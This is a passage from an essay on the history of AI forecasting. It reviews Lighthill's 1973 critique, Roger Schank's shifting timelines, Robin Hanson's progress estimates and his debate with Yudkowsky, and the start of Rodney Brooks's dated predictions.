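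Lighthill debated Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory in front of television cameras at the Royal Institution in London, on 4 July 1973 according to SIGART. The programme's listing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, describes him as very pessimistic about giving robots anything like human intelligence, even with the largest computers. McCarthy's notes, SAILDART's *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), show that he planned to say that human-level machines might take a long time, and to ask why anyone should call the field a failure after 25 years. That is a fair defence of the research, but it gives no reason to expect such machines soon.

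### What happened to the money

Michie's group was already in trouble when the report came out. *The Times* reported in June 1973 that the SRC had not renewed its main grant and that money from continental Europe was keeping the team together. Eleven American researchers wrote to Flowers to defend the group's work. Almost a year before the report appeared, an SRC computing panel had recommended spending about £500,000 on machine intelligence and setting up at least one new centre.

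Historians disagree about how much damage Lighthill did. Bushell calls the effect "seismic" and says that British funding for basic AI research dried up quickly. A short account published with the online copy of the *Lighthill Report* says that AI research continued despite a massive loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade. The disagreement is partly about which research to count, since robotics and other basic work suffered most.

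The report's effects are also hard to separate from Edinburgh's internal quarrels. Gregory had left in 1970, and the remaining researchers were arguing over administration and access to computers. In 1982 Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish by allowing the university to reorganise the work and sideline Michie. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Agar records that a review of British AI that year recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities, so the work there had clearly survived.

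Researchers in the United States feared that officials would use the report as an excuse to cut their funding. A speaker whose talk appears on Dreamsongs recalls that it did influence DARPA. But *Science* reported in June 1973 that the agency, which was spending about $4.5 million a year on AI, was already nervous about basic research, so the report may only have added to existing doubts.

Britain restored funding for AI in the early 1980s. In September 1982 the SRC's successor held a meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a category that included expert systems, and the meeting's findings became part of the Alvey Programme, a national programme of computing research. The new policy did not entirely reject Lighthill's advice, since he had said that automation would succeed by using detailed knowledge of one subject, as expert systems did. In 1986, shortly before the next AI winter,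 he told an interviewer that AI had developed "very much as I forecast".

### The forecast in the late 1990s and today

Lighthill's main forecast was correct. No general system of the type he described existed in 1997 or at the end of the century, and the scientists who had written to him with predictions for the 1980s and 2000 were wrong. British funding cuts can't explain this, because the United States did not build one either, and Michie had estimated that the American effort was at least twenty times the size of Britain's.

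Lighthill's prediction that the field would split was partly right. By the late 1990s, researchers in vision, speech and robotics had their own conferences and methods, and building general intelligence had little prestige. But AI survived as a field. Lighthill also helped bring about part of what he predicted, because he told a funder that work on general robots was failing.

He did worse on some narrower questions. He thought recognising handwritten characters was "completely out of reach", and that programs could learn to recognise speech only with tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. By the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques, and people could buy dictation software that recognised tens of thousands of words. Both relied on learning from examples. When Deep Blue won in 1997, it played far better chess than the programs he had seen, but its victory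 fits his account of how programs succeed, since it combined enormous speed with extensive human chess knowledge.

Large language models now come close to the system Lighthill said would not arrive in the twentieth century. They learn from data, draw on a very broad range of knowledge, and use it to translate, write programs and answer questions on most subjects. They don't contradict his forecast, which only ran to 2000, but they do undermine his reasons for it. He expected the combinatorial explosion to cancel out gains in computing power, and success to depend on designing detailed knowledge of each subject into a program, but neither has been true of language models.

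Training can also guide a search, which Sutherland could not see how to do in 1972. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, learned chess by playing against itself. Its programmers supplied the rules but no human advice about which moves to examine or how to score a position. Through this training, AlphaZero learned to ignore nearly all of the enormous number of possible games.

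## Roger Schank, 1974 to 2015: from ten years to not in his grandson's lifetime

Roger Schank spent much of his career trying to build the kind of program that Dreyfus and Lighthill thought would fail. He taught at Stanford from 1968, at Yale from 1974 and at Northwestern from 1989, and was a leading researcher on how computers might understand language. In the 1970s and 1980s he told reporters that machines as smart as people would arrive in his lifetime. By 2008 he believed they would not arrive even in his grandson's lifetime. He knew the difficulties first-hand, though mostly from working with one family of methods.

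### Scripts, and the programs that used them

In the late 1960s Schank developed conceptual dependency, a way of writing meanings in symbols. A program using it would record both "Mary gave John a book" and "John got a book from Mary" as the same transfer of a book from Mary to John.

Sentences also leave a lot out. Someone who reads that John ordered soup, paid the bill and went home will assume that he ate the soup. Schank argued that people know how a restaurant meal usually goes and fill in the missing steps. He called this knowledge a script. In *Information Is Surprises* (1996), he added that people learn most when a script fails, as when the waiter never brings the food and the customer has to work out why.

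Schank also thought that people understand new events by being reminded of old ones. He once complained to a friend that his wife always overcooked his steak. This reminded the friend of a time in England, thirty years earlier, when he couldn't get his hair cut as short as he wanted. In both stories, someone agreed to perform a service but didn't do it the way they were asked. Schank wanted a computer to store experiences under general descriptions like this one and retrieve the closest match when something new happened, an approach he called case-based reasoning.

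His students' programs worked, but only on a small scale. In *Where's the AI?* (1991), Schank recalled that SAM, from 1976, could summarise newspaper stories and answer questions about them, but was slow and could read only a few. FRUMP, from 1978, was much faster because it looked only for the gist. It covered about fifty subjects and succeeded on roughly three-quarters of the stories about them. The Defense Department wanted to use it, so Schank's laboratory hired people to enter more knowledge. After a year, the program was only slightly more robust.

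Schank then founded a company, which built a much narrower version of FRUMP called ATRANS. It read messages between banks about international money transfers. ATRANS took about thirty person-years of work beyond what his laboratory had already done, and its programmers spent much of their time on details such as abbreviations of banks' names. At that rate, a hundred equally narrow subjects would take about 3,000 person-years, unless the work on one made the next easier.

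### Ten years, then perhaps fifty

In about 1974 Eugene Charniak, another AI researcher, told Schank that he was promising too much. Schank replied that he thought he could do what he wanted in ten years. He told this story in 1984, on a panel at the American AI association's annual conference. According to the transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), he admitted that he had not done it, called Charniak a wise man and added that he might not manage it in fifty years.

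Schank was talking about his own research aims, which he didn't list, so neither figure is a forecast of AGI. Fifty years from 1984 is 2034. If his aim was for programs like SAM to read any ordinary story, language models reached it in the early 2020s, nearly fifty years after his conversation with Charniak.

Schank told the story because he was worried about expert systems, which were drawing researchers from universities into companies. A property developer had asked him to help with an industrial park where every firm would build expert systems. When Schank objected that nobody yet knew how to put everything a person knows into a computer, the developer replied that an expert system was just that.

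Drew McDermott of Yale opened the panel by describing a worst case in which, within five years, DARPA's plan for self-driving vehicles failed, Japan abandoned its national computing project, every AI start-up collapsed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said that "some" called this the AI winter, by analogy with nuclear winter, so the phrase was already in use. Schank later wrote that he had run a panel on the coming AI winter at the 1982 conference, though he may have applied the name in hindsight.

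Drew McDermott said he thought neither the worst case nor a milder version was very likely, but that researchers should discipline themselves and educate the public to make sure a winter didn't happen.

Schank was more worried. Large companies, he said, were setting up AI groups staffed by people who had done little more than read a book on the subject. When these groups disappointed the companies' presidents, the presidents might complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, and researchers could lose their funding.

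Two of the other panellists doubted it. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected many failures and a shake-out among the companies, but also enough successes to keep up interest, and he thought government funding would probably increase. An audience member reminded him that DARPA had severely cut its speech recognition research in the 1970s. Ohlander put the chances of that happening again at "nil".

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had designed the expert system R1, didn't see why disappointed customers would give up on AI. They might overestimate what a system could do, how easily their staff could build one, how often projects succeeded or how accurate a finished system would be. In each case he expected them to become better informed and carry on. A member of the audience replied that many of the companies with the most money to spend were relying on books and short courses, and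 had high expectations.

Later accounts often credit the warning to Marvin Minsky. A history hosted by the software company Scry AI, for example, lists him and John McCarthy among those who gave it. Minsky is not a speaker in the printed panel discussion, and he is mentioned only because the journalist Mitchell Waldrop had just met him at a seminar. McCarthy spoke once, from the audience, to invite people to organise workshops.

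### The winter that followed

DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing research towards high-performance numerical work. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, attributes the retreat partly to disappointing projects and partly to the Reagan government's budget cuts. It also notes that DARPA's speech recognition research was going well.

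The market for expert systems collapsed because most companies couldn't develop the skills to use the software. The programs were meant to replace experts, but companies needed new experts to maintain them. By 1989 Digital Equipment Corporation had 59 technical staff looking after R1 and its other expert systems. R1 saved Digital a lot of money, but few companies could afford that many specialists.

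Schank was right about why companies would be disappointed. He was less accurate about what would happen next, because DARPA had its own disappointments and budget problems and didn't need company presidents to complain. Ohlander and John McDermott were wrong to expect a reasonable number of successes to protect the field.

The collapse did not happen exactly as Drew McDermott had sketched it, although Communications of the ACM says it did. Japan kept its project going into the 1990s, and some of the best-known expert-system companies lasted well beyond his five-year timeline. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) records that the Carnegie Group was acquired in 1998 and Inference Corporation in 1999, while IntelliCorp did not sell its assets until 2019.

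None of those companies exists today. In 1983, Schank had written in *The Current State Of AI* that "the entire future of AI as a field" depended on the success of the AI companies. The field survived their failure, partly because researchers continued some of its most important work under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition.

### Not in his lifetime

Schank had doubts about his answer to reporters long before he withdrew it. In *Information Is Surprises*, a chapter in a 1995 book, he wrote that twenty years of work had taught him that AI was very hard, and that very intelligent machines might not arrive in his lifetime.

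In 2008 the website Edge asked its contributors what they had changed their minds about. Schank (2008), in *AI?*, wrote that he had changed his mind about his old forecast, which had seemed safe "since no one could ever tell me I was wrong". He now thought the field was "barely closer" to smart machines, and that AI "in the traditional sense" would not arrive in his lifetime or his grandson's. The economist Robin Hanson discussed the essay in his own argument about the pace of AI.

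Part of the change came from Schank's age, as he acknowledged. At 30, in 1976, he could expect to live for another four decades or more, compared with about two at 62. Someone who thought at both ages that smart machines were about thirty years away would have expected to live to see them only at 30. But age doesn't explain Schank's remark about his grandson, in which he pushed the date back by most of a century.

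He also wanted something more demanding than AGI. The machine he described would have intuitions, goals and a personality that came from its own existence, and would dream because it needed to. A machine could do the full range of human intellectual work without any of these.

Schank's later statements varied in strength. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he declared AI "dead" and said that a robot just like a person would never appear. In *Machines That Think Are In The Movies* (2015), he wrote only that machines would not think "any time soon". The same year, he told an interviewer in *Why Tech Giants Are Not Pursuing "Intelligent" AI* (Faggella, 2015) that he could no longer say it would happen in his lifetime. These statements are hard to compare, since the 2014 one is about what is possible and the interview remark is not a forecast. He gave no probabilities, so it is hard to tell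 whether his expectations changed between 2014 and 2015 or only his wording.

### Knowledge that people cannot state

Schank's main reason in 2008 was that people don't know what they know. They speak correctly without being able to explain how, and often work out the reasons for a decision after making it. A programmer who asks a specialist for rules will therefore get an incomplete account, some of it invented afterwards. This helps explain why expert systems disappointed, and it resembles Dreyfus's point about rules four decades earlier.

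This objection is much weaker against training a neural network, because the network learns from what people do, even if they can't explain it. A language model learns grammar from sentences by people who could never have written down the rules. Training on text helps less with skills that people rarely describe in writing, such as judging how firmly to hold an egg.

In 1991 Schank had dismissed a similar idea, that a sufficiently efficient machine could connect things without anyone explicitly representing them, and that intelligence would emerge as a by-product. He called this a belief in "magic bullets" and thought that some connectionists, as neural network researchers were known, might hold it. In the 1995 book he insisted that people would have to put in all the facts a machine might need, because it would not "mysteriously acquire" them.

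That was a serious mistake, though a common one. According to Communications of the ACM, the major AI textbooks of the period dealt entirely with symbolic methods. One from 1983 rejected learning from random networks in two sentences, on the grounds that nobody had made it work. Large language models start as networks with random weights and get most of their knowledge from training. Schank was closer to the truth when he said that a learning machine would have to read *The New York Times* every day, ask questions and hold conversations. Developers train language models on far more text than any newspaper has published, as well as on conversations and people's ratings of the models' answers.

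In 2015 Schank used IBM's Watson, which had beaten two champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, to show how little a machine understood. Given a clue about the anatomical oddity of George Eyser, an Olympic gymnast, Watson had answered "leg", but the oddity was that Eyser was missing a leg. Schank argued that Watson did not know why a missing leg was odd in a gymnast, and would not even have understood a question about why a disabled person might compete. His criticism of the answer was fair, though he wrongly thought that Watson depended on Google, when in fact it played without an internet connection.

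He went too far in treating Watson as typical of what statistical methods could do. Language models are also statistical, and they can usually explain both the oddity and why a disabled athlete might want to compete. People still disagree about whether this counts as understanding, but Schank had predicted that number crunching would not even produce such explanations.

His own project at the time provides another test. He had collected thousands of video stories from experts, and his program found the right one for whatever a user was trying to do. Before it could do so, somebody had to label each story with the points it made, the goals it described and the problems the expert had met. Schank wrote that "only people can do this". Language models can now do much of that labelling. They also generally give something like Schank's answer when asked what the steak and the haircut have in common,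 although they may have learned it from him.

Kristian Hammond of Northwestern University, a former student of Schank's, thinks that these models could revive Schank's ideas. Lohr quotes him in *In memoriam* as saying that Schank's work finally has the "partner technology" to become real. Hammond is hardly a neutral judge, but a system that retrieves relevant past cases and passes them to a language model does resemble what Schank wanted, except that software now does most of the indexing he had left to people.

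### Slower with every rule

Schank's second reason was that experts get faster as they learn more, while expert systems got slower as programmers added rules. A program that checks its rules one by one does slow down this way, taking ten times as long for 10,000 rules as for 1,000. But the language used for R1 already partly solved this problem by tracking which rules a new fact might affect, so the program did not have to recheck them all.

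Speed was probably not the main problem. Senator blames the failure of expert systems on their unreliability outside a narrow subject, their lack of common sense, their inability to learn and the cost of maintaining them, but doesn't mention slowness. Trained networks largely avoid slowing down as they learn more facts, because the number of calculations they make for each word depends mainly on their size and on how much text they are reading. Larger networks can hold more knowledge but cost more to run.

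Schank made a better argument about size in 1991. He wrote that a program that handles fifty real examples is usually more than ten times as large as one that handles five, because the exceptions multiply. A small demonstration was therefore worth little unless its method was likely to "scale up". This was a sensible way to judge the programs of the 1970s, and his experience with FRUMP supported it.

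But it is hard to know in advance which methods will scale. When Schank arrived at Yale, a colleague had a program that recognised the spoken numbers from one to ten, probably by comparing each sound with a stored example. Schank decided that this wasn't AI, because nobody could do the same for hundreds of thousands of words. By 1991 he conceded that computers had improved enough to make a program storing every English word conceivable. He had judged the method by the hardware available in 1974, much as Papert accused Dreyfus of doing with chess.

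### Learning from experience

Schank's most durable objection was that an intelligent system has to learn from what happens to it. In 1983 he wrote that a program that doesn't learn "is no AI program at all", and complained that Yale's programs could read the same story three times in a row without getting bored or even noticing. In 1991 he concluded that, by this definition, nobody had yet built any AI.

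Modern systems meet part of this requirement, since training is a form of learning. Schank claimed in 2014 that no computer "starts out knowing nothing and gradually improves by interacting with people", because this wasn't possible. Language models are now close to a counterexample. Their developers use people's reactions to improve them, although most of the models' knowledge comes from existing text.

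But most of this learning happens before anyone uses the system. A language model that is given the same story three times in one conversation can detect the repetition. If it is given the story in three separate conversations, it normally won't, because using a model does not usually change its weights. Many products compensate for this by saving notes from earlier conversations and giving them back to the model. That works for a user's preferences, but it is a limited substitute for the way a new employee improves over months of practice and correction.

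This matters for AGI even to someone who doesn't care whether a machine resembles a person. Much intellectual work depends on knowledge that people build up on the job. A machine that couldn't build up such knowledge, or make up for lacking it, couldn't do the full range of intellectual work.

### Specialised machines and missing money

Schank predicted "specialized intelligences" instead of machines like people. One would know every shipping accident that had ever happened and why, and another would know every good sales story. This described AI reasonably well for more than a decade, when developers built separate systems to translate, recognise faces, recommend films or play Go.

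Large language models changed that. A shipping company that wants Schank's accident expert can now give a general model access to its accident records, and a sales department can adapt the same model in the same way. Schank expected specialised products instead of general systems. Those products do exist, but developers increasingly build them from general systems.

His last reason was a lack of funding. He told Faggella that in the 1980s he would have predicted an intelligent machine in his lifetime, but that he hadn't known about the AI winter, and that the funding had been missing for thirty years. Since he had warned of that winter on a public panel, he presumably meant that he hadn't foreseen how long it would last.

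Schank meant funding for programs that copy human thought, which he contrasted with fast statistical computing. Those programs did lose support. But companies were already spending heavily on other kinds of AI in 2015, and Senator cites an estimate that corporate AI investment exceeded $252 billion in 2024. If AGI could come only from imitating human thought, the lack of money for Schank's approach would be a good reason to expect a long delay. The progress of statistical systems since 2015 makes that assumption much harder to defend.

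### How the 2008 forecast has fared

Schank died on 29 January 2023, aged 76, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Professor Emeritus Roger Schank Passes Away*. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, could write fluently on almost any subject but made elementary mistakes, and it was nothing like the machine with its own goals and personality that he had described. He was right that such a machine would not arrive in his lifetime, and his original forecast to reporters was wrong. The result is the same under the usual definition of AGI, unless one thinks the first chatbots already qualified.

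It is too early to judge the forecast about his grandson. A child alive in 2008 can expect to live into the 2080s, past the end of a career that begins in 2026. Schank based the forecast on the slow progress he had seen, mostly in symbolic AI, and on reasons that apply mainly to programs with hand-written knowledge. Deep learning began to replace those programs as the main approach around 2012. His point about learning from experience is still a valid criticism of present systems, but it doesn't justify expecting a delay of eighty years.

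Schank's prediction about his grandson's lifetime could also come true even if AGI is not far away. At the end of the 2008 essay he accepted that "a new kind of machine intelligence" might one day be smarter than people, though he thought it was a very long way off. If such a machine could do all the intellectual work that people do, it would be AGI, even if it never had a dream or a personality of its own.

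## Robin Hanson, 2008 to 2012: counting small innovations

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA. He wrote that after those years he had held much the same opinion as Schank expressed in his 2008 essay. At the end of May 2008, he called it the standard "old-timer" view on his blog. He also stated it in a form that people could use in calculations.

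### Distance divided by rate

According to the old-timer view, AI needs "lots and lots of little innovations", and experienced researchers have a rough sense of how many are still missing and how quickly the field finds them. Dividing the number still missing by the rate of discovery gives the wait. As a made-up example, if human-level general performance needed 10,000 more innovations and researchers found 50 a year, it would take 200 years.

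Unlike Dreyfus, Hanson did not say that computers lacked some essential ability. An impressive new program therefore does little to refute him, since it may represent only a few of the thousands of innovations required. But his conclusion depends on three assumptions:

- Researchers can judge the remaining distance, although nobody has ever built a human-level machine and so nobody has a list of what one needs.
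- The rate stays roughly the same.
- No single method does the work of many small innovations. Hanson thought that people who looked for big ideas mostly found the same old ones.

Hanson's forecast covers only machines that people design. It excludes "uploads", which are copies of a human brain in software, even though a good enough copy could do all the intellectual work its original did and so would count as AGI.

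Other veterans were disappointed too, but for reasons that don't all fit Hanson's account. Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, one of the most literal attempts to build AI by accumulating small pieces. In a 2008 essay he complained that the rest of the field kept looking for ways to avoid that labour. At a panel at MIT in 2011, Marvin Minsky and Patrick Winston, who had directed MIT's AI laboratory for 25 years, criticised the lack of progress and called for a return to the curiosity-driven research of the field's early days. Winston mostly blamed researchers' retreat into narrow specialties, including neural networks, which began to transform the field a year later.

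If Lenat, Minsky and Winston were right, progress was slow because researchers had made poor choices. In that case the past rate is a bad guide to the future, because researchers could choose differently.

### Yudkowsky's objections

At the time, Hanson shared his blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expected machines to become able to redesign themselves. In his post of 31 May 2008, *A Premature Word on AI*, Yudkowsky responded to Hanson and Schank and argued that the problem of building a friendly general AI was not insurmountable. He and Hanson continued the argument in the comments.

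Yudkowsky did not accept that Schank's experience made him an authority on the future. Schank might know a great deal about the mind, but predicting six decades ahead was a different skill, and Yudkowsky saw no sign that Schank took care over it. He compared Schank to Einstein, whose knowledge of physics gave him no special authority about God. He described most of the field's elders as "formidable old warriors with hopelessly obsolete arms and armor". Yudkowsky said he would not argue with Peter Norvig, then at Google, about search, but he considered self-improving machines his own specialty and thought anyone who disagreed with him about them should answer his arguments.

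Hanson pointed out that the old-timers were still working in 2008 and presumably kept up with new developments. He also suspected that Yudkowsky's standard was self-serving. He guessed that Yudkowsky did not defer to people younger than himself, and that in twenty years Yudkowsky would find reasons to think the best age was about his own age at the time. Yudkowsky denied thinking that the young were generally more trustworthy. He expected to be past his best at forty, and said he was writing for successors who would read him as teenagers.

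Hanson was right to be suspicious of a standard of expertise that favours the person proposing it. But experience helps in estimating a rate only while the methods stay much the same. Schank had worked mostly with hand-written knowledge, so "obsolete arms" fairly described his experience.

Yudkowsky's more substantial argument compared AI research with evolution. Researchers had to do a lot of work for each special-purpose program, just as natural selection, before there were people, slowly produced one specialised animal after another. An observer at that time might have concluded that general intelligence was impossible. Then humans gained an enormous advantage over other species, using brains that natural selection had not shaped for building guns or space shuttles. Yudkowsky thought this could have happened only if a few deep principles made a very large difference.

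Hanson replied that human intelligence might require a few big innovations as well as many small ones. Researchers might already have all the big ones, and would then be right that a shortage of small ones was holding them back. This seemed odd to Yudkowsky, because he did not understand some basic things about how a mind could reason about itself, and he knew of nobody who did.

The evolutionary argument shows that years of slow, specialised progress don't rule out a general system. It doesn't help predict the date, since hundreds of millions of years of animal evolution came before humans. One commenter suggested asking the people doing the most impressive practical work whether a breakthrough was close, because they ought to be able to sense it. They would probably have been a poor guide, since deep learning's breakthrough was only four years away and few researchers outside that specialty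 expected it.

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed in November 2008 with a longer debate, which they published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They mainly discussed how fast an already capable machine could improve itself, rather than when AGI will arrive. But Hanson began with an example that also supports the old-timer view. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had the key ideas decades early, yet it never became radically productive, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

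Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's team differed from the first humans mostly in how directly each improvement made the next one easier. The example shows that a few good ideas are not enough, but not that people have to supply all the small insights.

### Twenty years of progress, by subfield

In August 2012 Hanson went to a conference on probability in AI, two decades after presenting his own work to the field. The demonstration that impressed him most was of a program that wrote sentences about simple videos. Human judges assessed 2,247 pairs of a video and a sentence the program had written about it. They rated the sentence true in 601 pairs (26.7 per cent) and thought it described an important event in 178 (7.9 per cent).

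In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that over twenty years, researchers in the areas he knew best had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance from their starting point to human-level abilities. A few others at a conference with twenty years' experience roughly agreed and had not noticed any acceleration. Over the next five years, he put the same question to researchers he met at conferences, talks and private events. He wanted them to judge each field as people had conceived it twenty years before, because anyone looking back can define a field around whatever succeeded.

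If *f* is the share of the distance covered in twenty years, covering the rest at the same rate would take 20 × (1 − *f*) / *f* years. The last column of this table applies that formula to each named researcher's answer.

| Added | Researcher | Subfield | Covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
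| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given | Over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | 0 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
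| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early vision in humans | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | Not given | 380 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster for 2 to 3 years | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster for 5 years | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster for 5 years | 380 |
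| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

Hanson concluded in 2012 that, at current rates of progress, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, "and maybe a great many centuries". In a later book, he estimated that half of AI's subfields would take two to four centuries to reach human level. A broadly capable machine would probably take longer, because it would need most of the subfields to reach that level.

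The sample is small and consists of people Hanson happened to meet. Meese studies human vision, so his answer may not describe progress in machines. The two robotics answers matter for HLMI, which includes physical work, but much less for AGI. Nobody in the sample answered for neural networks or for machine learning as a whole.

The percentages are also guesses about a quantity with no unit, and the formula magnifies small differences between them. An answer of 5 per cent rather than 10 adds 200 years to the forecast. Probably no one can tell those two figures apart when nobody knows what the finished machine will require.

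### If the rate changes

The assumption of a constant rate matters even more. Five per cent in twenty years is 2.5 per cent a decade, and at that rate the remaining 95 per cent takes 380 years. If the rate instead doubles every decade, researchers cover 5 per cent of the distance in the next decade, then 10, 20 and 40, for a total of 75 per cent after forty years. The last 20 per cent, at 80 per cent a decade, takes another two and a half years, so the wait falls to about 43 years. If researchers covered 10 per cent in the first twenty years, the same doubling cuts the wait from 180 years to about 33.

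Counted from 2012, those waits end in about 2055 and 2045, well within the career of a researcher who starts in 2026. A single doubling that then levels off only halves the original figures, to 190 and 90 years. The old-timer view could therefore still be right if progress speeds up once, but not if the speedup keeps compounding.

The summary in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) mentions only one respondent who noticed progress accelerating, but the table below it, which AI Impacts kept updating, lists four. Three of them, Kelley, Kautz and Legault, answered in 2015 or 2016 and dated the change to between about 2011 and 2013, when deep learning was taking over. Hanson thought progress in his own area had slowed over thirty years, because the computer scientist Judea Pearl had published such an important book on probability in 1988. If one book can change a field's pace that much,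 twenty years is a short period for calculating a rate.

Researchers who named a date for human-level AI usually put it a few decades away, which is hard to reconcile with these answers. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, suggested that Hanson might have picked slow subfields or people who were hard to impress.

A larger survey in 2016 asked machine learning researchers how far their area had come since they started working in it. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied Hanson's method to 107 of the answers. The median estimated wait for human-level AI, counted from 2020, was 36 years, compared with 372 for Hanson's respondents. Two-thirds of the researchers said progress was accelerating.

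Hanson suggested that the difference might come from experience, since he had asked only people with at least twenty years in a field. He was partly right:

| Time in the area | Number of answers | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 years |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 years |

These figures don't show whether newcomers or veterans have the better estimate. Someone who arrived three years ago and thinks the field has covered a tenth of the distance since then implies a wait of only 27 years. A veteran averages those three years with many slower ones, which gives a longer wait. The newcomer's estimate is better if the recent pace continues, but not if it is a passing boom. AI Impacts also notes that newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen. Even the veterans of 2016 implied a much shorter wait than Hanson's respondents,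 though there were only eight of them.

### Deep learning and Sutton's argument

Weeks after Hanson published his estimate, a deep neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Within a few years, researchers were using similar networks for speech, translation and games.

It is too early to judge the forecast of at least a century, which runs until 2112 or later. The answers about language are easier to test. If progress continued at a constant rate, Cardie's estimate would put human-level language processing in 2093 and Kautz's would put it in 2196. Language models already translate, summarise and answer questions about as well as most people, and often better, though they still make mistakes that a person wouldn't. These were central problems in the field in the 1990s, so the forecasts look too late even under Hanson's rule about old definitions. General models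 can also usually describe a short video correctly, while the program that impressed Hanson in 2012 did so about a quarter of the time. Robotic grasping has improved much less.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, offered an explanation in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers repeatedly try to build their own knowledge of a problem into a program. This helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress then levels off. General methods that can use more and more computation eventually work better, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He gave chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples, and named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale this way.

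Sutton thought the contents of a mind were hopelessly complex, and concluded that people should build methods that can discover this complexity rather than write it down themselves. The old-timer view doesn't account for this approach. Hanson may well have been right that a capable mind consists of thousands of specialised tricks, but researchers don't have to invent each one if a network can learn them in training. In that case, the rate at which people invented such tricks in the past is a poor guide to how long the rest will take.

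Hanson's account still has some merit, because deep learning itself depends on many small improvements that thousands of engineers make to network designs, training procedures, data and chips. Sutton's examples are also successes chosen in hindsight, mostly on problems with a clear measure of success or plenty of data, so they don't guarantee that more computation will produce whatever present systems lack. But an improvement in how networks learn can help with language, images and programming at once, whereas Hanson's calculation treats progress in each subfield as separate.

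### What Hanson said in 2019

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, Hanson still thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He acknowledged that researchers often say 40 or 50 years when asked for a date, but he trusted those answers less because people who think about a distant goal in the abstract tend to neglect awkward details, while a researcher who has worked on the same problems for twenty years remembers the obstacles that remain.

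Hanson based much of his argument on what he called lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few large jumps. He said most innovation consists of many small improvements, citing the gradual gains in the best locomotives since about 1800. He accepted that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016, was something of a jump, but thought it no more unusual than earlier jumps in computing.

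How lumpy progress is greatly affects the chance of AGI within a career. Hanson gave the example of an average wait of two centuries. If AGI depended on one sudden discovery that was equally likely in any year, the chance would be 1 in 200 each year, or about 18 per cent over 40 years. If it depended on steady accumulation, the wait might be 10 per cent longer or shorter than two centuries, and the chance within 40 years would be close to zero. Hanson thought progress was closer to steady accumulation.

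Hanson said that examples of big innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his mind. Language models only partly fit his view, because he used lumpiness to describe tools as well as progress. He expected most of the value in any toolkit to come from specialised tools, and little from the most general ones. Language models improved fairly smoothly over a long series of releases, as he would have predicted. But the result was a single, very general tool that took over work from many specialised ones, which is not how he had expected intelligence to develop.

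Hanson also said he would be very surprised if anyone with broad experience of AI thought the field was close to AGI. In 2008 he had named two old-timers, Peter Norvig and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who tried to explain their view to a conference of enthusiasts. Four years after the interview, Norvig, who had as much experience as anyone Hanson had asked, argued that AGI had already arrived, though he used a generous definition. Brooks has remained a sceptic.

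## Rodney Brooks, 2018 to 2026: predictions with dates

Rodney Brooks, whom Hanson counted among the old-timers, made predictions that come due every few years, whereas nobody can check Hanson's forecast of at least a century until 2112. Brooks scores his predictions himself, in public.

Brooks began graduate work on AI in January 1976. He later ran MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), published on New Year's Day, gave dates for predicted events in three fields: cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. Brooks promised to review the predictions every January until 2050, when he will be 95. He complained that pundits were making wild predictions about AI without taking responsibility for being right or wrong.

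### How the dates work

Brooks used three kinds of date. "No earlier than" a year means the event will not happen before then, "by" a year means it will have happened by then, and "not in my lifetime" means not before 2050. He chose dates by asking how far a technology had already come. He put it a long way off if nobody had demonstrated it in a laboratory, and thought it might come fairly soon if companies already sold something similar in large numbers.

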